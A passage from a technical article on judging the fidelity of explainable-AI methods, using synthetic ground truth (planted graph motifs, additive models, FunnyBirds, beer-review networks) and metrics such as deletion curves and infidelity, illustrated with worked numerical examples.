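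Exact copies of a feature are easy to avoid in a table, but in more complex data a second way to predict the label can go unnoticed. The clearest evidence comes from graph networks, which process graphs (sets of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule). Tortorella (2025) describes the usual evaluation, in which the explainer scores the importance of each node or edge and the evaluator compares these scores with a planted motif, a small pattern of nodes that determines the graph's label.

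Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that this procedure fails whenever the network does not use the planted edges, because then even a perfect explainer won't find them. They listed several ways this could happen. The graph may contain redundant evidence, or the network may be too weak to learn the rule. The network may also treat one class as the default and use evidence only for the other, which leaves nothing to highlight in graphs of the default class. In one of their three replacement tasks, called infection, the network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected node, and the right explanation is the path between them. Faber and colleagues scored only the nodes with a single shortest path, so that each has only one right explanation.

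Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second way to predict the labels in three of four planted-motif datasets. They trained three types of graph network on each dataset: GIN and GC, which learn separate weights for each layer, and GESN, which applies the same untrained, randomly initialised layer repeatedly and learns only how to predict the label from the result. All the networks reached 100% accuracy. In BA2Motif, a graph belongs to one class if it contains a "house" of five nodes and to the other if it contains a five-node ring, which has one edge fewer. Every graph has 25 nodes, so the average number of edges per node is always 2.08 in the house class and 2.00 in the ring class. A network can get every label right from this average without recognising a house.

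Fontanesi and colleagues therefore made a second reference, which marks the nodes with more than three edges. They scored the same Integrated Gradients explanations against both references by area under the curve.

| Network | Score against the planted motif | Score against well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 |

GESN probably used the average number of edges, which would mean the explainer was right about both networks, although it looks flawless on GIN and mediocre on GESN when scored against the planted reference. This argument is slightly circular, because it infers what the networks did from explainers whose fidelity is in question. But CAM, which works differently, also scored 1.000 for GESN against the second reference on all three datasets. The fourth dataset adds further support. Its label depends on the colour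 of a house, and the average number of edges covers the same range in both classes, so the networks could not use it as a shortcut. On this dataset, Integrated Gradients and CAM scored at least 0.947 against the planted motif on all three networks.

### Features that help without being related to the label

Suppressor variables cause a different mismatch. A suppressor has no relationship with the label by itself, but it helps a model predict the label by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose s is how far a patient's blood sugar is above or below average, and the label is 1 if s is positive. A meter shows x₁ = s + n, where n is the meter's error, and a blank sample gives a reading of the error alone, x₂ = n. The blank sample contains no information about the patient, so x₂ is unrelated to the label. But x₁ − x₂ equals s, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. If s and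 n are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a model given only x₁ would be right 75% of the time.

An evaluator who defines the important features as those related to the label would assign x₂ zero importance. They would then count the correct explanation of the model as an error, because it gives x₂ as large a weight as x₁, with the opposite sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what many popular explainers return in a two-feature problem like this one. Most of those explainers give the suppressor, x₂ in this example, some importance.

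Wilming and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the explainers, because a doctor who saw x₂ on the list might conclude that it was related to the disease. This danger is real but comes from reading a description of the model as a description of the patient. By the standard of fidelity, the explainers that gave x₂ no importance described this model incorrectly.

### The blame problem

After a low score, an evaluator doesn't know whether the explainer misdescribed the model or the model learned something other than the planted rule. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. OpenXAI's dataset has it too, despite its careful design. Akhavan Rahnama trained a network on a two-dimensional version with four clusters. In one cluster, the mask switched off the horizontal feature, so the reference gave that feature no importance. But the nearest part of the network's decision boundary separated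 that cluster from its neighbour along the horizontal axis, so the feature did affect the network's output. Making features independent within each cluster doesn't prevent this, because a feature can still help the network separate one cluster from another.

The problem can also distort conclusions about which data are hard to explain. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of the 4,082 datasets and chose 11 that ranged from the model's best performance to its worst. Preliminary tests of LIME and Anchors indicated that fidelity varied with the model's performance. But the model had learned the least of the planted rule on the datasets where it performed worst, so even explanations that described the model perfectly would have matched the reference less well on those datasets.

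High scores can also mislead. An explainer that detected correlations in the data without using the model would score well on any dataset where the planted features were the ones most correlated with the label.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A geneticist who uses a model to find genes involved in a cancer wants the features responsible for the label, so the planted features are the right reference even if the model missed some of them. An auditor who wants to know why a bank's network refused an applicant needs the features that influenced the prediction.

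### Checks and remedies

The simplest precaution is to draw every feature independently, so that no feature can stand in for another. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does this in seven of its eight synthetic datasets and adds a correlation of 0.8 between two features in the eighth. Using only independent features would make the test too easy, because real features are correlated and explainers handle correlation differently. It makes sense to start with independent features and add correlations once the explainer has passed.

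Making columns independent does not prevent cues that are properties of the whole input, such as the number of edges in a graph. Evaluators can search for such cues by computing a few obvious summaries, such as the brightness of an image, the area its shapes cover or the length of a text, and checking whether any of them predicts the label. For BA2Motif, comparing the average number of edges in the two classes would have been enough. Once evaluators know the cue, they can balance it across the classes when generating the data, as in the dataset of coloured houses.

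A more direct check is to shuffle the planted feature, x₁, among the held-out inputs, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measure the trained model's accuracy again. In the income example, shuffling x₁ would leave the accuracy at 100%, and shuffling x₂ would reduce it to about 50% if half the applicants are above the threshold. The evaluator would know before running any explainer that the planted reference was wrong for this network. The reverse check is to shuffle everything except the planted features, which should leave the accuracy almost unchanged. When features are correlated, shuffling creates combinations that never occur in the training data, such as two different values for the same income, so the result is less certain.

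Shuffling one feature at a time is also not enough for some rules. Suppose an applicant is approved for having either a high income or a guarantor. For someone with both, the model may use both features, but its decision changes only when they are removed together. The list of planted features doesn't determine how an explainer should divide the credit between them, so an evaluator should either avoid these inputs or decide on the right answer in advance.

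The explainer can also be applied directly to the generating function, without a trained model, because explainers such as LIME and KernelSHAP only need a function that takes an input and returns an output. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) uses synthetic rules in place of a trained model. The reference then describes the same function that the explainer is explaining, so any error comes from the explainer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this approach cannot test explainers that need access to a learned model's internals.

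Oh tests explainers that look for interactions, which are pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the function x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, for example, only x₃ and x₄ interact. Oh runs each explainer on the function that generates the data and on models fitted to noisy data from that function. An explainer's score is the share of its top k pairs that truly interact, where k is the number of interacting pairs in the function.

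| Explainer | Generating function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method, localized CBFI | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| k-SII, based on Shapley values | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| H-statistic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |

The first two rows are averages over individual inputs, while the H-statistic gives one ranking for the whole dataset. All three methods are almost perfect on the generating function, so the fitted models contribute to their later errors. The H-statistic falls to 0.152 on the neural network, but the network had evidently learned the planted interactions, because the other two methods both ranked the true pairs first on it when Oh averaged their scores over the inputs. The fall is therefore mostly due to the H-statistic itself. A likely reason is that it measures an interaction as a fraction of the two features' combined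 effect, so a tiny accidental interaction between two nearly irrelevant features can get a high value.

Oh's method also scored lower than k-SII on the neural network, 0.856 against 0.948, and the network cannot be the whole reason for that gap either. Oh attributes it mainly to sampling noise in datasets with several weak interactions at once. Running more than one explainer at each level therefore narrows down where an error comes from, though it cannot show exactly how much each source contributes. An explainer that works on a smooth formula may also make errors on the small steps and bumps of a fitted model, so a perfect score on the generating function is only a minimum requirement.

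### Why human annotations do not solve the problem

Instead of inventing data, an evaluator could ask people to mark the important part of a real input, such as the outline of a dog in a photograph or the words that make a review negative. The data is then more realistic than a synthetic dataset, but people mark what they would use themselves, and the model may use something else. Akhavan Rahnama argues that comparisons with human explanations therefore suffer from the blame problem too, since people and models often rely on different knowledge to do the same task.

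Agreement with human marks measures an explanation's plausibility. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the animal in 70% of photographs and by the grass in the other 30%. A perfect explainer would match people's outlines of the dog in only 70% of the photographs. A program that outlined the dog every time without using the network would match them in all of the photographs, but it would hide the cases where the network relied on the grass, which a developer needs to see.

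Human marks are also harder to correct than planted features. The maker of a synthetic dataset can remove a redundant cue or shuffle a feature and observe the result, but nobody can list all the cues in a real photograph. People also disagree about what to mark, and Moustafa notes that this makes benchmarks built on their annotations subjective. The marks become useful once other tests have established that an explainer is faithful to the network, because a heatmap that falls outside the outline then suggests that the network has learned the wrong thing.

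## Taking the right answer from the model itself

A trained model may make little use of the planted features. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026), for example, one model relied more on redundant features than on the planted ones. Evaluators can avoid this problem by taking the reference explanation from the model itself. They can choose a model simple enough to read, build a network that provably ignores part of its input, or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes.

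### Transparent models treated as opaque

The synthetic classifiers in Guidotti's 2021 study are readable, but the explainers can only query them. Some are sets of rules. If a rule refuses applicants with both an income below 30,000 and a past default, that rule is the reference explanation for anyone refused under it, and a good explainer should return those two conditions and no others.

Guidotti's other classifiers for tabular data are formulas. The Python library teex, which reimplements them, generates a random formula in which each feature appears either in its own term, such as a square or a sine, or in a term with another feature, such as a product. The classifier returns 1 if the sum of the terms is above zero and 0 otherwise. To explain an input x, teex finds the nearest example of the opposite class, and then the example of x's class that is closest to that one. The reference explanation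 is the formula's gradient at this second example, which lies near the boundary between the classes.

The library then rescales each feature's values to run from −1 to 1 across the inputs it is explaining, which makes the reference depend on the other inputs. In teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, the same input has the reference (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) in a dataset of 100, (1, 1, 1, −1) in a batch of ten and (1, 1, 1, 1) by itself. Rescaling each feature separately also prevents the comparison between features that a ranking needs, so evaluators who use this library should compute the unscaled gradients instead.

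*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) summarises Guidotti's results. As the number of features grew, rule-based explainers missed some of the features in the rules. Feature-attribution methods overlooked some relevant features and gave wrong weights to others. Guidotti also found that a surrogate could agree closely with a model's outputs and still give a wrong explanation.

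The finding about wrong weights depends on whether the gradient is the right reference. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) objects that a feature can have a negative slope and a positive contribution. Suppose a feature x adds 4x − x² to the output and x = 3. The feature contributes +3, but its slope is −2, because raising it would lower the output. An explainer that correctly reports +3 would have the wrong sign by Guidotti's reference.

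### Models that are sums of separate effects

Carmichael and Scheirer use models whose output is a sum of effects, F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ, where each effect depends on one feature or on a few features together. The contributions can be read directly from such a model, so the reference for a given input is the value of each effect at that input.

An effect that involves two features has no direct counterpart in a feature attribution. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm, MatchEffects, therefore groups effects that share features and compares each group's total in the model with its total in the explanation. For example, the model F(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃ has effects of 6 and 4 at the input (2, 3, 4). The algorithm compares the 6 with the sum of the explainer's numbers for x₁ and x₂, and the 4 with its number for x₃, so the explanations (3, 3, 4) and (6, 0, 4) both score perfectly. If every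 feature interacted with every other, the algorithm could check only the overall total. To flag such cases, Carmichael and Scheirer also report how closely the groups of features in the model and the explanation overlap, which is 0.75 for F.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested five explainers on 2,000 random formulas. One formula might be x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, with two more features that have no effect. Errors grew for every explainer as the formulas gained features and interactions. LIME returned no explanation for many of the harder formulas, which left the easier ones in its average and made it seem to improve with more features.

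They also trained additive models on real data. Some were neural networks with a separate small network for each effect, and others were generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve to each effect. The table gives the cosine distance from the reference, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 is perfect. PDP (partial dependence) averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed. MAPLE fits a local linear model to examples chosen using decision trees.

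| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | PDP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 | 0.001 |
| House prices, network | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 | 0.001 |
| Credit, GAM | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 | 0.003 |
| Credit, network | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 | 0.049 |

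SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because exact Shapley values would always match the reference. When a model is a sum of effects, the exact Shapley values of the features in an effect add up to that effect's value minus its average over the data, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Any error SHAP has here comes from estimating the Shapley values from samples.

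The conversion is less fair to LIME, because it can produce a wrong contribution even when LIME describes the model's local behaviour correctly. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each of LIME's coefficients by the feature's value. If an effect is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9. A linear surrogate that fits perfectly around that point has a slope of 6, which becomes a contribution of 18, twice the true value. This may explain some of LIME's large errors on the curved GAMs.

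XAI-Bench, from Liu, Khandagale and colleagues' *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), explicitly defines the right answer as exact Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates. This makes it the right reference for testing the accuracy of SHAP's estimates, but it can't show whether Shapley values are the description a user needs.

### A network that provably ignores some words

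In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) wanted a reference for a neural network trained on a real task. They used networks that read beer reviews and predict the reviewer's rating, from 0 to 1, for the beer's appearance, aroma or palate (how it feels in the mouth). Each network has a selector, which picks some words from the review, and a predictor, which sees only those words.

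An unselected word can still matter if it influences the selection. Suppose the selector picks only "very" from "very good" because "good" follows it, and the predictor has learned that "very" means a top rating. Then "good" affected the rating although the predictor never saw it. To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back into the network as if they were the whole review, and kept the review only if the selector picked all of those words again. The predictor then receives the same words as before, so deleting all the unselected words together leaves the rating unchanged. This doesn't prove that each unselected word is irrelevant on its own, since the effects of two such words could cancel out.

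The researchers also needed words that certainly mattered, so they deleted each selected word in turn and called it clearly relevant if the predicted rating moved by at least 0.1. They put the other selected words in a "don't know" group, because a word that has no effect by itself may be essential in combination with others. Only 12% to 23% of the reviews, depending on the aspect, passed both checks.

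An explainer makes an error on this test if it ranks an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The worst error is ranking an unselected word first. L2X, the third explainer in the table, learns to pick a fixed number of words that carry the most information about the model's output.

| Explainer | Error | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | top word is unselected | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
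| LIME | any misranked word | 24.4% | 32.1% | 13.9% |
| SHAP | top word is unselected | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| SHAP | any misranked word | 16.8% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| L2X | top word is unselected | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| L2X | any misranked word | 28.9% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

In one review, the only word clearly relevant to the palate rating was "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, and L2X left "gorgeous" out of its top 13 words. A person judging the explanations by how plausible they looked would probably have approved of "mouthfeel", since it is another word for palate.

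Some of SHAP's misrankings may not be mistakes. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9. Deleting "nice" changes nothing, while deleting "very" lowers the output to 0.7. But the correct Shapley values are 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", because "nice" would matter a great deal if the other words were missing. An explainer that calculated Shapley values perfectly would therefore fail the beer test on a review like this. This defense doesn't apply to L2X, because the test was designed for explainers that select words. L2X did worse than SHAP on both errors for all three aspects. Camburu and colleagues suspect that the main reason is that L2X must be given the number of important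 words in advance.

### Removing one part of the input at a time

Most networks don't select words, so evaluators need a method that works with any architecture. They can remove one component of the input and use the change in output as that component's importance: g = f(x) − f(x without the component). If a network's score for the right species is 12 for a picture of a bird and 7 for the same picture without the beak, the beak's importance is 5. This reference answer describes the model correctly even when the model is inaccurate or has learned the wrong features.

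Removing the beak is difficult. Covering it with a grey square produces an out-of-distribution input, unlike those the model was trained on, and the model may react to the square as well as to the missing beak. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) solved this problem in *FunnyBirds* by drawing cartoon birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, which come in several versions, giving 2,592 possible combinations. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as species. To remove a part, they draw the scene again without it.

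They also trained the networks on incomplete birds by removing a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the 50,000 training images. A bird with missing parts no longer has a single right label, so they trained the networks to give equal probability to every species that fitted the remaining parts.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. For each of 500 test images, they ranked the five parts by how much the network's score fell and compared this ranking with the explanation's, using Spearman's rank correlation. They rescaled the published score so that 0.5 means no relationship, which makes weak results look better than they are. The table shows four explainers' results converted back to ordinary correlations. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches.

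| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The best explainer is different for each network, and RISE's 0.58 on the transformer is the highest correlation among the 24 combinations. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks, the correlations they rechecked changed by up to 0.06, so the differences on ResNet-50 mean little. The explainers did better at identifying which parts mattered than at ranking them by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the explainers are poor at judging relative importance or a single number per part is too simple a description of these networks.

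LIME scores 0 on this part of the benchmark because Hesse and colleagues reduced its explanations to a map of important and unimportant pixels and did not derive a ranking of the parts from it. The zeros count towards LIME's overall score of about 0.3, even though it scored between 0.86 and 0.91 for identifying the parts that mattered.

### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this method beyond colour images. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which made some species indistinguishable and left 47 species. They turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. To remove a wing from a time series, they removed the wing from the picture and traced the new outline, measuring distances from the same centre as before.

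For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use three features with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label comes from Cortez and Embrechts' sine rule, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and a threshold of 0.6. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tests explainers on a four-feature version of this rule and uses the same reference, (4, 2, 1, 0), for every input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead calculate a separate reference for each input from the trained network. They lower one feature by one step and record how much the output falls. This needs no baseline value, and the altered input could always have occurred in the data.

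They tested nine explainers, though not all on every type of data. DeepLIFT compares the activity of a network's neurons with their activity on a baseline input. The two versions of T-SHAP calculate Shapley values for stretches of a time series. LORE fits a decision tree to artificial inputs near the one it explains, then derives rules from the tree.

| Explainer | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: AUC | Outlines: similarity | Outlines: AUC | Tables: similarity |
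|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
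| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

The underlying network for tables had an F1 score of 0.98, the one for silhouettes 0.89, and the model for outlines 0.63. Because the reference comes from the model itself, it can still be used with the outline model, whose low score would make planted features nearly worthless as a reference.

No explainer does well in every case. RISE scores highest on outlines. It also works most like the reference, since it hides whole stretches of the series and measures the effect on the output. KernelSHAP treats every point on the outline as a separate feature and scores close to zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think it misses the connections between neighbouring points, and that the simplified background data they used to keep the calculation manageable may also have lowered its score.

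### A reference close to a gradient

The plain gradient's high score for tables, 0.980, is close to a comparison of the gradient with itself. The reference is the change in output for a step of 0.01. Dividing that change by 0.01 gives almost exactly the gradient, and the division doesn't affect the similarity score, which ignores overall scale.

The following example applies the explanations directly to the sum of sines at the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) to show how much depends on the size of the step. The first feature is 0.9, where the sine curve is nearly flat, so a small step has little effect, but setting the feature to 0 would remove most of the total. The table gives each feature's share, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1.

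| | x₁ = 0.9 | x₂ = 0.5 | x₃ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: lower the feature by 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Reference: set the feature to 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Shapley values with a baseline of 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Compared with the small-step reference, the gradient has a similarity score of 0.99 and the Shapley values have 0.52. If the evaluator instead computes the reference by setting features to 0, the gradient scores 0.51 and the Shapley values score 1.00. Neither explanation is wrong, because a gradient and a contribution are different quantities.

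In the experiment, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used a baseline or replacement value of 0, so their scores of 0.560 to 0.642 are weak evidence of whether they misdescribed the network. The silhouette results support this reading, because the reference there removes whole parts of the bird and the gradient has no lead over Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. An evaluator could check this by repeating the experiment with larger steps, such as 0.1 and 0.5, and seeing whether the order of the explainers changes.

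The silhouettes also favor, though more mildly, explainers that score whole patches, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, because every pixel in a part has the same importance in the reference. Gradient methods give each pixel its own value, and a speckled map loses points even if its total for each part is right. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by adding up the pixel values within each part before they compare.

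### When either of two parts is enough

Removing one part at a time, like shuffling one feature at a time, gives misleading results when parts can replace each other. Suppose a network adds 0.9 to its output if a bird has a red beak or a striped tail, and another 0.1 if it has webbed feet. A bird with all three gets an output of 1.

| | Beak | Tail | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when this part is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
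| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Without the beak, the tail still adds the full 0.9, and vice versa, so the reference gives all the importance to the feet. An explainer that named only the feet would get a similarity score of 1. The Shapley values would get 0.1, even though removing the beak and tail together lowers the output by 0.9.

FunnyBirds contains a lot of this redundancy. Because the 50 species are a small random sample of the possible combinations, four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. A bird should still fit only one species about 86% of the time after losing its tail, and about 96% of the time after losing its eyes. In those cases, a perfect classifier would be as certain as before. Hesse and colleagues measure the network's raw score, which can fall even when the probability barely changes, so their reference isn't simply zero. But ranking the parts by how far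 the score falls may be a poor guide to how much the network relies on each one, which could help explain the low correlations.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference assumes a model that processes each part separately, and they defend the assumption by arguing that most explainers also return one number per part. The assumption is reasonable if the bird's parts have roughly separate effects on the network's output, which an evaluator can check by removing pairs of parts. The quantity f(x) − f(x without A) − f(x without B) + f(x without both) is zero if the effects of A and B add up. For the beak and tail in the example, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. Keeping or removing each of five parts gives only 32 versions of a bird, and the FunnyBirds networks were trained on images with any number of parts missing, so an evaluator can safely use all 32.

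When removing pairs of parts takes too much computation, Camburu and colleagues' "don't know" group is a good precaution. A part matters if deleting it changes the output. If the output stays the same, the part may still matter, so the evaluator shouldn't penalise an explainer for naming it.

### Whether simple models are a fair test

Camburu and colleagues object to tests on linear models and decision trees because these simple models may not represent the large networks that people want to explain. Carmichael and Scheirer reply that ordinary networks contain more interactions, and more complicated ones, than their additive models do, so nobody should expect an explainer that does badly on the additive models to do well on ordinary networks.

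The reply is convincing as a rule of thumb, and it is supported by the fact that errors grow with each added interaction. It applies only to failures, since success on a simple model is no evidence of success on a large network. It also requires that the explainer really failed. LIME's contribution of 18 for an effect worth 9 resulted from how the evaluators converted its output, and someone who took it as a failure might discard an explainer that describes local behaviour well.

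Failures also don't always carry over from one model to another. LIME's error on the credit data was 0.949 for the GAM but only 0.193 for the additive network. Both models are transparent, but an evaluator who had tested only the GAM would have badly underestimated LIME on the network. Evaluators should therefore test on models with an architecture and data similar to those of the model in use. The beer-review networks and FunnyBirds come closer to this than a formula does, because they provide reference answers for trained neural networks. Some researchers now also study language models whose internal circuits they know.

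FunnyBirds contains only cartoon images. Hesse and colleagues compare it to a controlled laboratory experiment, which gives clear evidence by leaving out much of the real world. They tried adding photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. They recommend also testing new explainers on natural photographs, although researchers can't redraw those scenes without a part such as the beak.

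## Measuring fidelity when no right answer is known

With an opaque model and real data, evaluators usually have no reference explanation, so they test whether the model behaves as it should if the explanation were true. A surrogate should give the same outputs as the model it describes. If an attribution ranks income first, removing income should change the output a lot. An explanation of what a model has learned should change when evaluators scramble the model's weights.

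### Surrogate agreement

When an explainer returns a surrogate, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the underlying model f give the same output:

agreement = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

Craven and Shavlik used this measure for TREPAN. It requires no access to the inside of the model, but correlated features such as income and postcode can make it misleading. Suppose a network refuses everyone with an income below 30,000 and ignores postcodes, while the surrogate refuses everyone who lives in the north of the city. Among 1,000 applicants, income and district are closely related:

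| | North: surrogate refuses | South: surrogate approves |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 30,000: network refuses | 485 | 15 |
| Higher income: network approves | 5 | 495 |

The surrogate and the network agree on 98% of the 1,000 applicants, yet anyone who reads the surrogate will wrongly conclude that the bank discriminates by postcode. If the evaluator shuffles the postcodes among the applicants, the network's decisions stay the same but many of the surrogate's change, and agreement falls to about 50%. This check only helps an evaluator who already suspects that the postcode is the problem.

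Agreement also looks high when one output is very common. If a network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) corrects for this by comparing how well the surrogate g and a simple reference r match the model f. The reference can be a constant prediction of the model's average output. For models that return probabilities, the disagreement D(g, f) is the average of (g(x) − f(x))², and the skill score is 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f). A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that matches the model only as well as the reference does scores 0.

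The score also depends on where the evaluator measures it. Burger trained a small neural network on a dataset with two features, chose 50 points on its decision boundary and fitted a surrogate around each point, using random perturbations with a standard deviation of 1. Over the whole neighbourhood, the average disagreement was 0.0536 and the skill 0.742. Within 0.3 of the point, disagreement rose to 0.1094 and skill fell to 0.258. About 4% of such perturbations land that close, so the overall average barely reflects the region that a local explanation should describe. The test was hard because the model's output changes quickly at the boundary and the perturbations covered most of the dataset.

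In another of Burger's experiments, on 250 census records, changing how the perturbations were drawn altered the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in their agreement with the model. Surrogates can therefore match a model about equally well but differ in which features they show as important.

Agreement measures for rules work similarly. Dasgupta and colleagues define the sufficiency of an explanation as the probability that another input to which it applies gets the same output. If a model labels a landscape "savannah" because it contains a zebra, other pictures with zebras should get that label too. For an Anchors rule, sufficiency is the same as the rule's precision. Dasgupta and colleagues also define consistency, as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same output. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its shares and constant add up to the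 output, but an explanation that always divided the output equally among the features would be too.

### Removing features in order of importance

Attributions make no predictions, so evaluators remove features and record how the model's output changes. In the deletion test, they set features to a baseline value one at a time, from the highest ranked by the explanation to the lowest. Plotting the output after each step gives the deletion curve. If the ranking is good, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. In the insertion test, evaluators start with every feature at its baseline value and restore the original values in the same order, so a good ranking gives a curve that rises quickly and has a large area under it.

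The bank's formula from earlier gives 40, 20, 10 and 0 points for an applicant's four features. Explanation A assigns them 50, 11, 9 and 0, and explanation B assigns them 40, 14, 16 and 0, so B puts the second and third features in the wrong order.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, removing in A's order | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Score, removing in B's order | 70 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

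The average drop over the three removals is (40 + 60 + 70)/3 = 56.7 for A and (40 + 50 + 70)/3 = 53.3 for B, so A does better. Deletion uses only the order of the features, so it does not penalize A for overstating the first feature by 10 points.

Researchers can also build explainers to do well on these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer directly on deletion and insertion. The explainer's scores on those two tests show how well the training worked, so evidence of fidelity has to come from a different measure.

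Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to explanations that select a set of features R, such as the words that led a model to call a review negative. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formulas:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the output. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those features should be enough to keep the output high. This sense of sufficiency differs from Dasgupta and colleagues'. If R is the top two features, A scores 60 on comprehensiveness and 10 on sufficiency, while B scores 50 and 20.

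The two measures can give opposite results when one feature can substitute for another. The earlier bird network, for example, adds 0.9 for a red beak or a striped tail and 0.1 for webbed feet. An explanation that selects only the beak has a comprehensiveness of 0, because the tail still adds the 0.9 when the beak is removed. Its sufficiency is 0.1, which is nearly perfect.

The prediction gap generalises these measures to any perturbation, such as adding random noise to the features. It is the average size of the change in output, which should be large when the evaluator perturbs the important features and small when they perturb the others. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a version based on accuracy. Fid⁺ is the loss of accuracy when the important features are missing, and Fid⁻ is the loss when only the important features remain. Counting correct labels discards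 much of the information about how far the score moves. For example, if the bank approves scores above 45, removing the top two features leads to a refusal under both A and B, and keeping only those two leads to an approval under both, so A and B get identical results.

### Checking the sizes of the attributions

Infidelity compares the change that an attribution predicts with the change that actually happens. The evaluator subtracts a perturbation I from the input and calculates

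infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where φ is the list of attributions and φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted from its feature. For the bank, removing one feature at a time, A's errors are 10, −9, −1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 81 + 1 + 0)/4 = 45.5. B's errors are 0, −6, 6 and 0, which gives 18. Lower is better, so B wins.

The formula treats each attribution as a slope, so the evaluator has to divide contributions, such as SHAP shares, by the amount removed before using the formula. The division changes nothing for the bank, because every amount removed is 1.

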